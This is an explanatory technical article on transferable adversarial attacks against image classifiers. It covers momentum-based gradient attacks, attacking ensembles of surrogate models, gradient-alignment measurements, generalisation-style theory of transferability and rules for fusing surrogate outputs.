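# Model Ensembles and Geometric Image Transformations in Transferable Adversarial Attacks

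## What is a transfer attack, and why do perturbations overfit one model?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "washer" or "airplane". An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still name the object correctly. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one classifier and uses it against another without knowing anything about the second classifier's inner workings.

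A perturbation made for one network sometimes also misleads another network with a different design and separate training. Researchers call this transferability. The effect is weak by default, and much research aims to strengthen it. Two common approaches are to compute a single perturbation against several models at once, and to compute it on copies of the image that the attacker has randomly resized, shifted, rotated or cut up. Both address the tendency of a perturbation made on one model to exploit that model's quirks.

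In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, to mislead another, the target. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, which means they can see its parameters and calculate gradients. The target is a black box, so the attacker can see neither its parameters nor its gradients. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can get from the target. Score-based attacks use its numerical outputs and decision-based attacks use only its labels, so both need to query it. Transfer attacks need no contact with the target until the attacker submits the finished image.

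An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images on which the attack succeeds, but the denominator varies between papers. Wang and colleagues divide by all the perturbed images, whereas Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, divide by only those that fooled the surrogate. The survey's definition usually gives a higher rate, but the difference is small when the attack fools its surrogate nearly every time.

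The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour channel of any pixel. With ε = 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a channel with value 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments to ε ≤ 16 because people see such a change as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

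### From one step to many

Let x be the clean image, y its true label and x′ the perturbed image. The loss J(x′, y) is a measure of how wrong the surrogate is. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. The untargeted attacker's problem is then:

maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value. The attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images. A targeted attacker replaces y with the chosen label and lowers the loss instead, which changes a plus sign to a minus in the formulas below.

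The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The gradient ∇J gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel up or down by the full ε. This would be exactly optimal if the loss were a linear function of the image, because ε limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

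This also explains how such small changes can matter. Take a linear classifier with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the perturbation shifts its score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs while the change to each stays the same. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. They tried the method on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, a case where the linear reasoning is exact, and the error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. (The budget there was a quarter of the whole brightness range, which is tolerable on digits that are nearly pure black and white.)

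Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a direction that raises the loss at x may be a poor one sixteen brightness levels away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each. Their basic iterative method now usually goes by the name I-FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255. They set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 for ε = 16.

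The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, adds a running sum g of past gradients and follows its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The sum starts at zero. Each gradient is divided by ‖·‖₁, the total of its absolute values, because gradients vary widely in size between steps. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 every earlier gradient counts as much as the current one. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that success against unseen models peaked at around 1. MI-FGSM has become the standard base attack, and researchers add ensembles, image transformations and other techniques to it.

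An example with three pixels and invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that ε = 16, α = 1.6 and μ = 1, and that the first gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), whose absolute values already sum to 1. After one small step, the attacker computes a second gradient, (0.2, 0.1, −0.1). Dividing it by the sum of its absolute values, 0.4, gives (0.5, 0.25, −0.25).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
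| Original value | 100 | 180 | 250 |
| First gradient | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| FGSM, finished | 116 | 164 | 255 |
| I-FGSM and MI-FGSM after step 1 | 101.6 | 178.4 | 251.6 |
| Second gradient, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| I-FGSM after step 2 | 103.2 | 180 | 250 |
| Running sum g in MI-FGSM | 1.1 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| MI-FGSM after step 2 | 103.2 | 176.8 | 250 |

FGSM takes a single step, and the third pixel stops at 255, the maximum brightness. I-FGSM then steps along the new gradient alone, so the second and third pixels return to their starting values. In MI-FGSM, the earlier push on the second pixel (−0.3) outweighs the later one (0.25), so the pixel keeps getting darker. The later push on the third pixel is strong enough to reverse its direction.

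### More steps, less transfer

Attacks that take many small steps are clearly better than single-step attacks at fooling the surrogate itself, but worse at fooling other models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, and concluded that an attacker without access to the target model should prefer a single step. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measured the gap with ε = 15 and an Inception-v3 network as the surrogate. It used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for this work, all of which the tested networks classified correctly before the attack. The figures are old but still illustrate the problem clearly.

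| Success rate (%) | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 27.5 |

I-FGSM fools its own surrogate almost every time, but it fools Inception-v4, a closely related model, only about one time in seven. FGSM, a cruder attack, fails on a third of the images on the surrogate but does better on all the other models. In machine learning terms, FGSM underfits the surrogate and I-FGSM overfits it. Dong and colleagues saw the overfitting develop gradually. As they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, its success rate against unseen models slowly fell, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. On the same pair of Inception networks, they measured a 22.8% success rate for I-FGSM after ten steps, while Xie and colleagues measured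 14.8% after nearly twice as many. This fits the pattern, although the two studies also used slightly different images and perturbation budgets.

According to Dong and colleagues, a more thorough search does worse because different networks have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has small, odd regions nearby where its label changes and other networks' labels do not. A greedy search can easily end in one of these regions. Momentum steadies the update direction and helps move the image past these regions. They confirmed that successive MI-FGSM updates point in more similar directions than successive I-FGSM updates.

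They also offered a simpler explanation, which that measurement cannot rule out. Steadier updates cancel each other less, so the final perturbation is larger overall within the same per-pixel limit, and its size alone may help it transfer. In the three-pixel example, I-FGSM has changed one pixel after two steps, while MI-FGSM has changed two. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full limit, which may also explain some of its advantage over I-FGSM.

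### The perturbation as a trained object

Dong and colleagues ended their paper by likening making a perturbation to training a model. Much later work relies on this comparison, which Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) spelled out in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. The pixel changes correspond to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the unseen target models to the test set, so transferability corresponds to generalisation. The I-FGSM figures are therefore unsurprising, since the attacker has fitted a couple of hundred thousand free values to a single training example, the surrogate.

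The comparison also suggests remedies, because ways to reduce overfitting in ordinary training are well known. They include using a better optimiser, such as one with momentum, adding more data, and training on altered copies of existing data, which is called data augmentation. For an attacker, more data means more surrogates, and data augmentation means altering the image before computing each gradient. Lin and colleagues call this "model augmentation", because a network with a harmless resizing or dimming step in front of it is in effect a slightly different network.

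The analogy with generalisation is imperfect, because the usual theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn more or less at random from the same source, and classifiers are not. Many share training data or a basic design, and some start from the same pretrained weights, so an "unseen" target may be almost identical to the surrogate or have a wholly different design. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended heavily on which surrogate was paired with which target, and that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the surrogate was a bad match, not that the target is robust.

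### Why anything transfers at all

Similar decision boundaries partly explain why attacks transfer, but the similarity itself needs explaining. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see and a small perturbation can flip. They call these patterns non-robust features. Networks trained on similar data learn similar ones, so a perturbation that flips them for one network also flips them for others.

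Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a particular wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set now looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on it classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have contained something predictive. The researchers then used a ResNet-50 to make such a training set and trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five designs is a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

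A more recent explanation, from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap and a push along one disturbs others. The experiments used small artificial networks and varied how strongly the training data forced separately trained copies to arrange these directions in the same way. Transfer between copies was 5% when the data left the arrangement free, 33% when it fixed it partly and 98% when it fixed it almost completely. The link is clear, but these were toy networks, and the paper describes transferability as "incompletely understood".

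### A common yardstick

Comparing attacks across papers is unreliable because the images, surrogates and baselines vary. Wang and colleagues built their February 2026 benchmark to fix this, rerunning more than a hundred attacks under uniform settings. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, with a perturbation budget of ε = 16/255 (16 brightness levels, with pixel values scaled so that white is 1). Untargeted attacks run for ten steps of 1.6/255 each, just enough to use the full budget, and targeted attacks run for 300 steps. By default, the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the base attack is MI-FGSM.

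The eight standard models are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The list also includes five defences. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples, and randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to clean the image before classifying it.

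I-FGSM still transfers worse than one-step FGSM, despite being stronger on the surrogate. It fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images, Inception-v3 on 17.7% and ViT on 7.5%, while FGSM reaches 49.2%, 32.8% and 11.9%. MI-FGSM reaches 37.4% on Inception-v3 and 14.5% on ViT. Overfitting to a single surrogate can be reduced further. The best attack that changes only the gradient calculation searches for a perturbed image around which the loss stays high, and it reaches 91.4% on Inception-v3 and 68.4% on ViT. Several other recent methods do worse than an older one under the same conditions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

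The benchmark's published average for each attack includes the surrogate itself, which hides much of the overfitting. FGSM leads I-FGSM by only 30.3% to 27.7% on that average, but by 28.7% to 21.7% when the surrogate is excluded. The success rate also counts images that the model would have misclassified without the attack. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score between 39.7% and 40.6% against the adversarially trained model, although they differ widely against other models, so most of that 40% is probably the model's error on clean images.

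## Why does attacking several models at once help?

An ensemble attack optimises one perturbation against several surrogates at once, which reduces overfitting in the same way as adding training data. A change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate does little to the others, so optimisation tends to produce changes that work on all of them. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on ImageNet networks and measured how similar the networks' gradients are.

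### Four surrogates and a fifth network as judge

Liu and colleagues used five networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The three ResNets share a design but differ in depth. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and gave each a target label far in meaning from the true one. In each round, they attacked four networks together and tested the resulting images on the fifth.

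For the targeted attack they minimised

−log((p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4)

where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen label. They ran 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, and at each step added up the updates for the four surrogates. They set no limit on individual pixels. Instead they adjusted the step size and reported the root mean square change, which ranged from about 17 to 31 brightness levels. An attack with the now usual budget of ε = 16 can never exceed 16 on that measure, so these perturbations are larger than those in most later work.

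| Target network | Untargeted, one surrogate (%) | Untargeted, four surrogates (%) | Targeted, one surrogate (%) | Targeted, four surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81 | 100 | 1–5 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87 | 99 | 1–2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83 | 98 | 0–2 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 79–81 | 94 | 1–2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95 | 95 | 0–1 | 11 |

The ranges cover the four possible single surrogates. Untargeted attacks already transferred well from one surrogate, and the ensemble made them nearly perfect with smaller perturbations (about 17 levels instead of 23). Targeted attacks improved far more. With one surrogate, they almost never made another network predict the chosen label, but with four they did so on 11% to 46% of the photographs. Perturbation size doesn't explain this improvement, because the targeted perturbations were about equally large, at roughly 31 levels with one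 surrogate and 30 with the ensemble.

Some of the gain may come from a better chance of including a surrogate that resembles the target, not just from using more models. When a ResNet was the target, the ensemble contained two other ResNets, and these three targets had the highest targeted rates. When VGG-16 or GoogLeNet was the target, the ensemble contained no closely related model. But resemblance alone was not enough, since images crafted on a single ResNet made another ResNet predict the target label at most 5% of the time. With only 100 photographs, each figure near 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

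The ensemble attack did not always fool its own surrogates, which gave the chosen label on 63% to 99% of the images. An attack on a single surrogate achieved 97% or more. The ensemble formula maximizes the average probability of the chosen label across the surrogates, so it does not require each one to be fooled. As when reducing overfitting, the attacker accepts a worse fit to the training set (the surrogates) for better results on the test set (unseen models).

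### Nearly orthogonal gradients, aligned boundaries

Liu and colleagues found that different networks have gradients that point in very different directions, so similar gradients are unlikely to explain why attacking an ensemble helps. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients on the same photograph. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, with the highest values between ResNets.

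These values are small but not negligible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. Gradients at neighbouring pixels are related, so the cosine expected by chance is probably somewhat larger. For a short step of fixed length, the rise in the target's loss is proportional to the cosine between the step and the target's gradient. At a cosine of 0.04, the attacker must move 25 times as far to raise the loss by the same amount as a step along the target's own gradient.

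The experiments show a gap of about that size. Perturbations of 1 to 2 brightness levels always fooled the surrogate they were made for, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of those images correctly. At around 23 levels, most of the images fooled the other networks too. With random noise of the same strength, the networks still classified 67% to 86% of images correctly, so a perturbation's direction matters as well as its size.

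Orthogonal gradients also don't prevent a joint attack on two known models. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) points out that a step along the average of two orthogonal gradients raises both losses, although the attacker needs a larger perturbation. A single step can raise both losses unless the gradients point in opposite directions.

Liu and colleagues' one-step ensemble attack was weaker, with untargeted success of 77% to 81% on the held-out network. They suggested this was because the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's, which seems too strong. Even if four members' gradients were orthogonal to each other and equally long, their average would have a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. A more likely cause is that the gradient changes along the way, as they also observed, so a long straight step soon relies on an outdated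 gradient.

They then looked at decision boundaries, the borders at which a network's label changes. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted a flat slice through the space of images around it. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction at right angles to it. In this slice, each of the five networks gave the correct label only in a limited area around the photograph, and the edges of the five areas nearly coincided. The boundary was closer to the photograph along the gradient axis than along the random one, even in the backward direction, where the network at first becomes more confident in the true label.

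The two findings are compatible because a gradient describes how the loss changes right next to the photograph, while the boundary lies some distance away. Networks can therefore disagree about the gradient and still largely agree about the boundary. The slice also showed a small region inside VGG-16's correct area where only that network gave a wrong label. Dong and colleagues blamed this kind of odd region for overfitting. These pictures come from a single photograph, though, so they can only illustrate the explanation.

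A second slice followed the direction of a targeted perturbation made on every network except ResNet-101. The areas in which the four surrogates gave the target label lined up well. ResNet-101's area had nearly the same centre but was much smaller. This suggests that targeted attacks gain so much from an ensemble because the attacker has to hit a small area, and several surrogates together help to locate its centre. Reaching that area also takes many steps. In the slices around the fish, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so moving in a straight line rarely leads to the target label. Even with an ensemble, one-step targeted attacks reached it at most 1% of the time.

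Matching errors are further evidence that networks share weaknesses. When a perturbation made on VGG-16 misled two networks at once, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although 999 wrong labels were possible.

### A toy model of averaging

A simple calculation shows how averaging can bring out a weak common signal. This toy model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that model i has the gradient

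gᵢ = s + qᵢ

where s is a part that all models share and qᵢ is private to model i. Each entry of s is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and each entry of qᵢ is random with mean 0 and variance 9. The private parts are independent of each other and of s.

The attacker averages the gradients of N surrogates. The shared part stays as it is, but the private parts partly cancel, and their variance falls from 9 to 9/N. Each entry of the average therefore has variance 1 + 9/N, and each entry of the unseen model's gradient has variance 1 + 9 = 10. The two have only s in common, so their covariance is 1. With many pixels, the cosine is very close to the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

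cosine = 1 / √(10(1 + 9/N))

The same method gives the cosine between the average and the gradient of any one surrogate, √((1 + 9/N)/10).

| Number of surrogates | Cosine with an unseen model | Cosine with each surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.32 |

As the ensemble grows, its direction aligns less with each surrogate and more with the unseen model, until the two columns meet. Each extra surrogate adds less than the one before, and going from one to seven gives about half of the possible gain. The cosine with the unseen model can't exceed 0.32, however many surrogates are used, because part of that model is unique to it and the attacker can't learn that part from other models.

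Liu and colleagues measured lower cosines than the toy model's starting value of 0.10. Raising the private variance to 49 gives a cosine of 0.02 between any two models, in the middle of the measured range. Four surrogates then roughly double the cosine to 0.04, and an unlimited number reach 0.14. Targeted success in their experiment rose by a much larger factor. One reason may be that a label changes only once the image crosses a boundary, so a modest improvement in direction can take many images across.

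The toy model describes one step from one point, but real attacks take many steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked gradients during I-FGSM attacks on pairs of networks. After the first few steps, the surrogate's and target's gradients often became steadily less alike. The private part may therefore grow during the attack, which would make averaging more useful in later steps but also lower the limit on what it can achieve. The assumption that private parts are independent is also doubtful, because networks of the same family probably share some quirks, and averaging does not remove quirks that all the surrogates share.

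*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between models' gradients predicted transfer almost perfectly among differently defended versions of a small network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also treats aligned gradients as a sign that attacks will transfer, but warns that the cosine counts every pixel as active, whereas hardened models suppress many of the less sensitive regions. Low cosines also occur in newer networks. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average of only 0.024 between its surrogates and a wider set of models under MI-FGSM.

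The prediction that extra surrogates help also holds beyond Liu's five networks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), every ensemble attack tested performed better on average across nine vision transformers and eight convolutional networks as the number of surrogates rose from four to six to eight. Later work fits the improvement to a logarithmic scaling law, in which each doubling of the ensemble improves the attack by about the same amount.

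### Expected loss over many models

The toy model treats surrogates and targets as random draws from one population. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on the same assumption, adapting the theory of how trained models generalise. In that theory, a model generalises if its average loss on the training examples is close to its expected loss over all examples. Yao and colleagues apply this to attacks by treating the surrogates as the training examples, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

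For a perturbed image x, let ℓᵢ(x) be the loss of surrogate i. The attacker can compute the empirical loss, which is the average over the N surrogates:

L_E(x) = (ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_N(x)) / N

What the attacker wants to raise is the expected loss L_P(x), the average over the whole population of models. Let x* be the image within the perturbation budget that has the highest expected loss. The transferability error of x is how far it falls short:

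TE(x) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x)

The error is never negative, and it is zero for a perturbation that transfers as well as possible. The first result is that it is at most twice the largest gap between the two kinds of loss:

TE(x) ≤ 2 · max |L_P − L_E|

The proof is short. The attacker chose x to maximise the empirical loss, so L_E(x) is at least as large as L_E(x*). Adding the difference L_E(x) − L_E(x*) to the error can therefore only increase it. Rearranging the terms gives

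TE(x) ≤ [L_P(x*) − L_E(x*)] + [L_E(x) − L_P(x)]

and each bracket is no larger than the biggest gap. In words, x can be worse than x* only to the extent that the surrogates misrepresent the population, once at x* and once at x. The argument assumes that the attacker really finds the image with the highest empirical loss. Attacks such as MI-FGSM only search for it, so in practice there is an additional error from the search.

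The second result splits the expected loss in two. Suppose that the true label is y = 1 or −1, that a model outputs a number f, and that the loss is the squared error (f − y)². Writing f̄ for the average output over the population, Yao and colleagues obtain

TE(x) = L_P(x*) − (f̄ − y)² − Var(f)

Yao and colleagues call the squared term vulnerability because it is large when the average model is badly wrong. They use the variance to measure diversity, or how much the models' outputs differ on the perturbed image. Since both terms reduce the error, they advise attackers to choose surrogates that are strong and diverse, but add that attackers can't maximise both at once.

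The third result is an upper limit on the error that depends on the number of surrogates. It uses a measure of complexity that works as follows. Toss a coin for each surrogate, then look for an image that has a high loss on the surrogates that came up heads and a low loss on those that came up tails. If such an image exists for nearly every set of tosses, the attacker can tailor images to arbitrary groups of surrogates, and a high loss on the ensemble proves little about other models. The complexity R_N is the average degree to which this succeeds. For simple layered networks, Yao and colleagues show that

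R_N ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · l) + 1) · B · T / √N

where l is the number of layers, B limits the size of the input, and T is a product of the sizes of the layers' weights. The limit shrinks with more surrogates and with smaller weights.

With high probability, the transferability error is at most 4R_N plus a second term, which also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N but grows with the statistical dependence between the surrogates. The theory therefore supports using many simple surrogates that are as independent as possible.

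### How far the theory holds

The split into vulnerability and diversity is the bias-variance identity from statistics, applied to models instead of training sets. It holds for any image and any population of models, but it does not by itself show that diversity makes attacks succeed. Take two models, a true label of 1, and a rule that a negative output counts as a wrong answer. If one perturbation makes both models output −0.5, both are wrong and the average squared loss is 2.25. If a second perturbation makes them output −1.5 and 0.5, the average output is unchanged, but the variance rises from 0 to 1 and the average loss rises to 3.25. The second perturbation is better as measured by loss, yet it fools only one model instead of two.

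The variance in the identity also covers the whole population, including the targets, which attackers don't choose. Picking more varied surrogates does not change how a given target responds to a given image, so the case for diverse surrogates has to rest on the upper limit or on experiments.

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on 54 small networks. They combined six designs (three fully connected and three convolutional, each with one to three layers) with three ways of altering the training images and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They trained the networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They then attacked the networks with up to 20 steps of MI-FGSM and tested the resulting images on a separately trained ResNet-18.

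Success and loss both rose with the number of attack steps on all three datasets. The variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. It rose and then fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its trend depended on the design and the weight decay. Success also rose when Yao and colleagues enlarged the ensemble to as many as 18 surrogates. On CIFAR-10 the variance sometimes fell as they added surrogates, but it was about a hundred times smaller than the vulnerability term and hardly mattered.

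These results support using more surrogates, but they provide little evidence for the benefit of diversity as the theory defines it, since vulnerability accounts for almost all of the change. They also don't show how much of the gain comes from the number of surrogates alone. Yao and colleagues added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards, and the ResNet-18 target is convolutional, so the ensemble became more like the target as it grew.

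The evidence on simpler surrogates is mixed. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the weights, the attack worked best at an intermediate cap, and the convolutional networks still classified more than 95% of the images correctly at every setting. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned three surrogates with a different loss, which also made their weights somewhat smaller. MI-FGSM's success rate then rose from 66.0% to 68.9% on ResNet-50 and from 37.3% to 39.0% on a vision transformer. These gains are small, and the new loss may have helped for reasons other than the smaller weights.

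The upper limit is too loose to predict anything for ensembles of realistic size. Yao and colleagues write out a version for fully independent surrogates, the most favourable case. If this version is to hold with 95% probability, its second term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until the ensemble has about 170 members. The best choice of the formula's free parameter only lowers this to about 90. With 18 surrogates, the written-out version's limit on the error is about three times the largest possible loss.

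Real surrogates often share training data, so they are not independent either. They tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore include a term for dependence in their formula, but they don't estimate it for real networks. In a simplified example, they assume that a core group of models determines how well the attack transfers. Their limit still shrinks to zero if the core grows more slowly than the ensemble, but not if the core remains a fixed share of it. The theory gives a reason to expect large ensembles to help, but it can't predict by how much.

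### Flat regions and mismatched models

A vision transformer is unlikely to be a random draw from the same population as a set of ResNets. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, therefore treat surrogates and targets as coming from separate populations, and argue that earlier methods wrongly assumed a single one. Yao and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that the population can be defined broadly, for example as all models with a low error rate. But attackers pick surrogates because they are easy to download or train, and models chosen this way may not represent such a broad population.

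Zheng and colleagues start from the PAC-Bayes theorem, a standard result that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new examples than on its training data. In their notation, risk measures how badly the attack fails, so the attacker wants it to be low. They show that, with high probability, the risk on targets is at most the sum of the following:

- **Surrogate risk:** the average failure on the surrogates that the attacker used.
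- **Sharpness:** how much that failure can increase if the perturbed image moves a short distance ρ in the worst direction.
- **Discrepancy:** how differently surrogates and targets can respond to images that already work well on the surrogates, plus a small related constant.
- **Confidence term:** an allowance for having only a limited number of surrogates.

Besides averaging, the main factor is how sharply the loss changes around the adversarial image. An unseen model's loss can be pictured as a slightly shifted copy of the surrogates' loss landscape over the space of images. A small shift is enough to spoil an attack that works only at one narrow point, while an attack in a broad flat region still works. The hole in VGG-16's decision area is one such narrow point. An ensemble makes the optimiser less likely to settle there, because a hole in one surrogate's area adds little to the average,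 but plain averaging does not require the final image to lie in a flat region.

Experiments give some support to the flatness explanation. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack that looks for flat regions where the surrogates' best points lie close together. The attack raised the average cosine similarity between the surrogates and the wider set of models from 0.024 to 0.032. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes between a loss that stays nearly constant around the image and a gradient that stays small there. Its attack combined both kinds of flatness and, with pairs of surrogates, transferred better than earlier gradient-based attacks, including to adversarially trained models.

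Zheng and colleagues regard flatness as insufficient, because a region that is flat for every surrogate may not exist in a very different target. The discrepancy term covers this case. The attacker can't calculate it without the target, so it can only guide the choice of surrogates. Zheng and colleagues recommend mixing convolutional networks with transformer-like ones, and normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones, since these groups have different weaknesses. They also recommend taking several snapshots of each network during training. In their experiments, both the search for flat regions and the varied surrogates contributed to success.

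Their limit is even looser than Yao's for small ensembles, because the confidence term grows with the number of colour values in the image. For a 299 by 299 pixel image, with ρ equal to the perturbation budget, more than 40,000 surrogates are needed to bring that term below 1, the largest possible risk. A larger ρ shrinks the term but increases the sharpness, because the worst case covers a wider area.

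The discrepancy term nevertheless points to a weakness of ensembles. Averaging over surrogates cancels the differences between them, but it does not remove features that all of them share and the target lacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ensemble attacks did consistently well against convolutional networks, but their results against transformers varied more.

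## How should the models be combined, and how many are worth using?

An attacker with several surrogates must combine their outputs into one update of the image at every step. Attackers usually do this by averaging the surrogates' probabilities, raw scores or losses, and each choice gives more weight to different surrogates.

### Three things to average

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of label y. For N surrogates with logits zᵢ and probabilities pᵢ for label y, the three fusion rules are:

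- Probabilities: J = −log((p₁ + … + p_N) / N)
- Logits: J = −log(the softmax probability of y for the logits (z₁ + … + z_N) / N)
- Losses: J = −(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N

The 2016 experiments with five networks averaged probabilities. Wang and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with the other two rules.

A case with only two labels shows how the rules differ. Let mᵢ be surrogate i's margin, which is its logit for y minus its logit for the other label. Under every rule, the attacker's gradient is a weighted sum of the margin gradients ∇mᵢ. Apart from the sign, surrogate i's weight is:

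- Probabilities: pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (p₁ + … + p_N)
- Logits: (1 − p̄) / N, where p̄ is the probability that corresponds to the average margin
- Losses: (1 − pᵢ) / N

This example uses two surrogates, A and B, with invented probabilities. In the untargeted attack, y is the true label. A gives it a probability of 0.98 and B gives it 0.20, so B is already fooled. In the targeted attack, y is the attacker's chosen label. A gives it 0.20 and B gives it 0.001, so B is much further from being fooled than A.

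| Fusion rule | B's share of the weight, untargeted (B already fooled) | B's share of the weight, targeted (B resists more) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 89% | 0.6% |
| Logits | 50% | 50% |
| Losses | 98% | 56% |

In an untargeted attack, averaging losses gives nearly all the weight to the surrogate that is already wrong, because the loss of a confident, correct surrogate barely changes when the image does. In a targeted attack, averaging probabilities gives almost no weight to the surrogate furthest from predicting the target class. This may be why the 2016 targeted attack failed on up to 37% of images against its own surrogates. Averaging logits weights the margins equally in both attacks, but a network whose logits vary more widely still has more influence because its margin gradients are larger.

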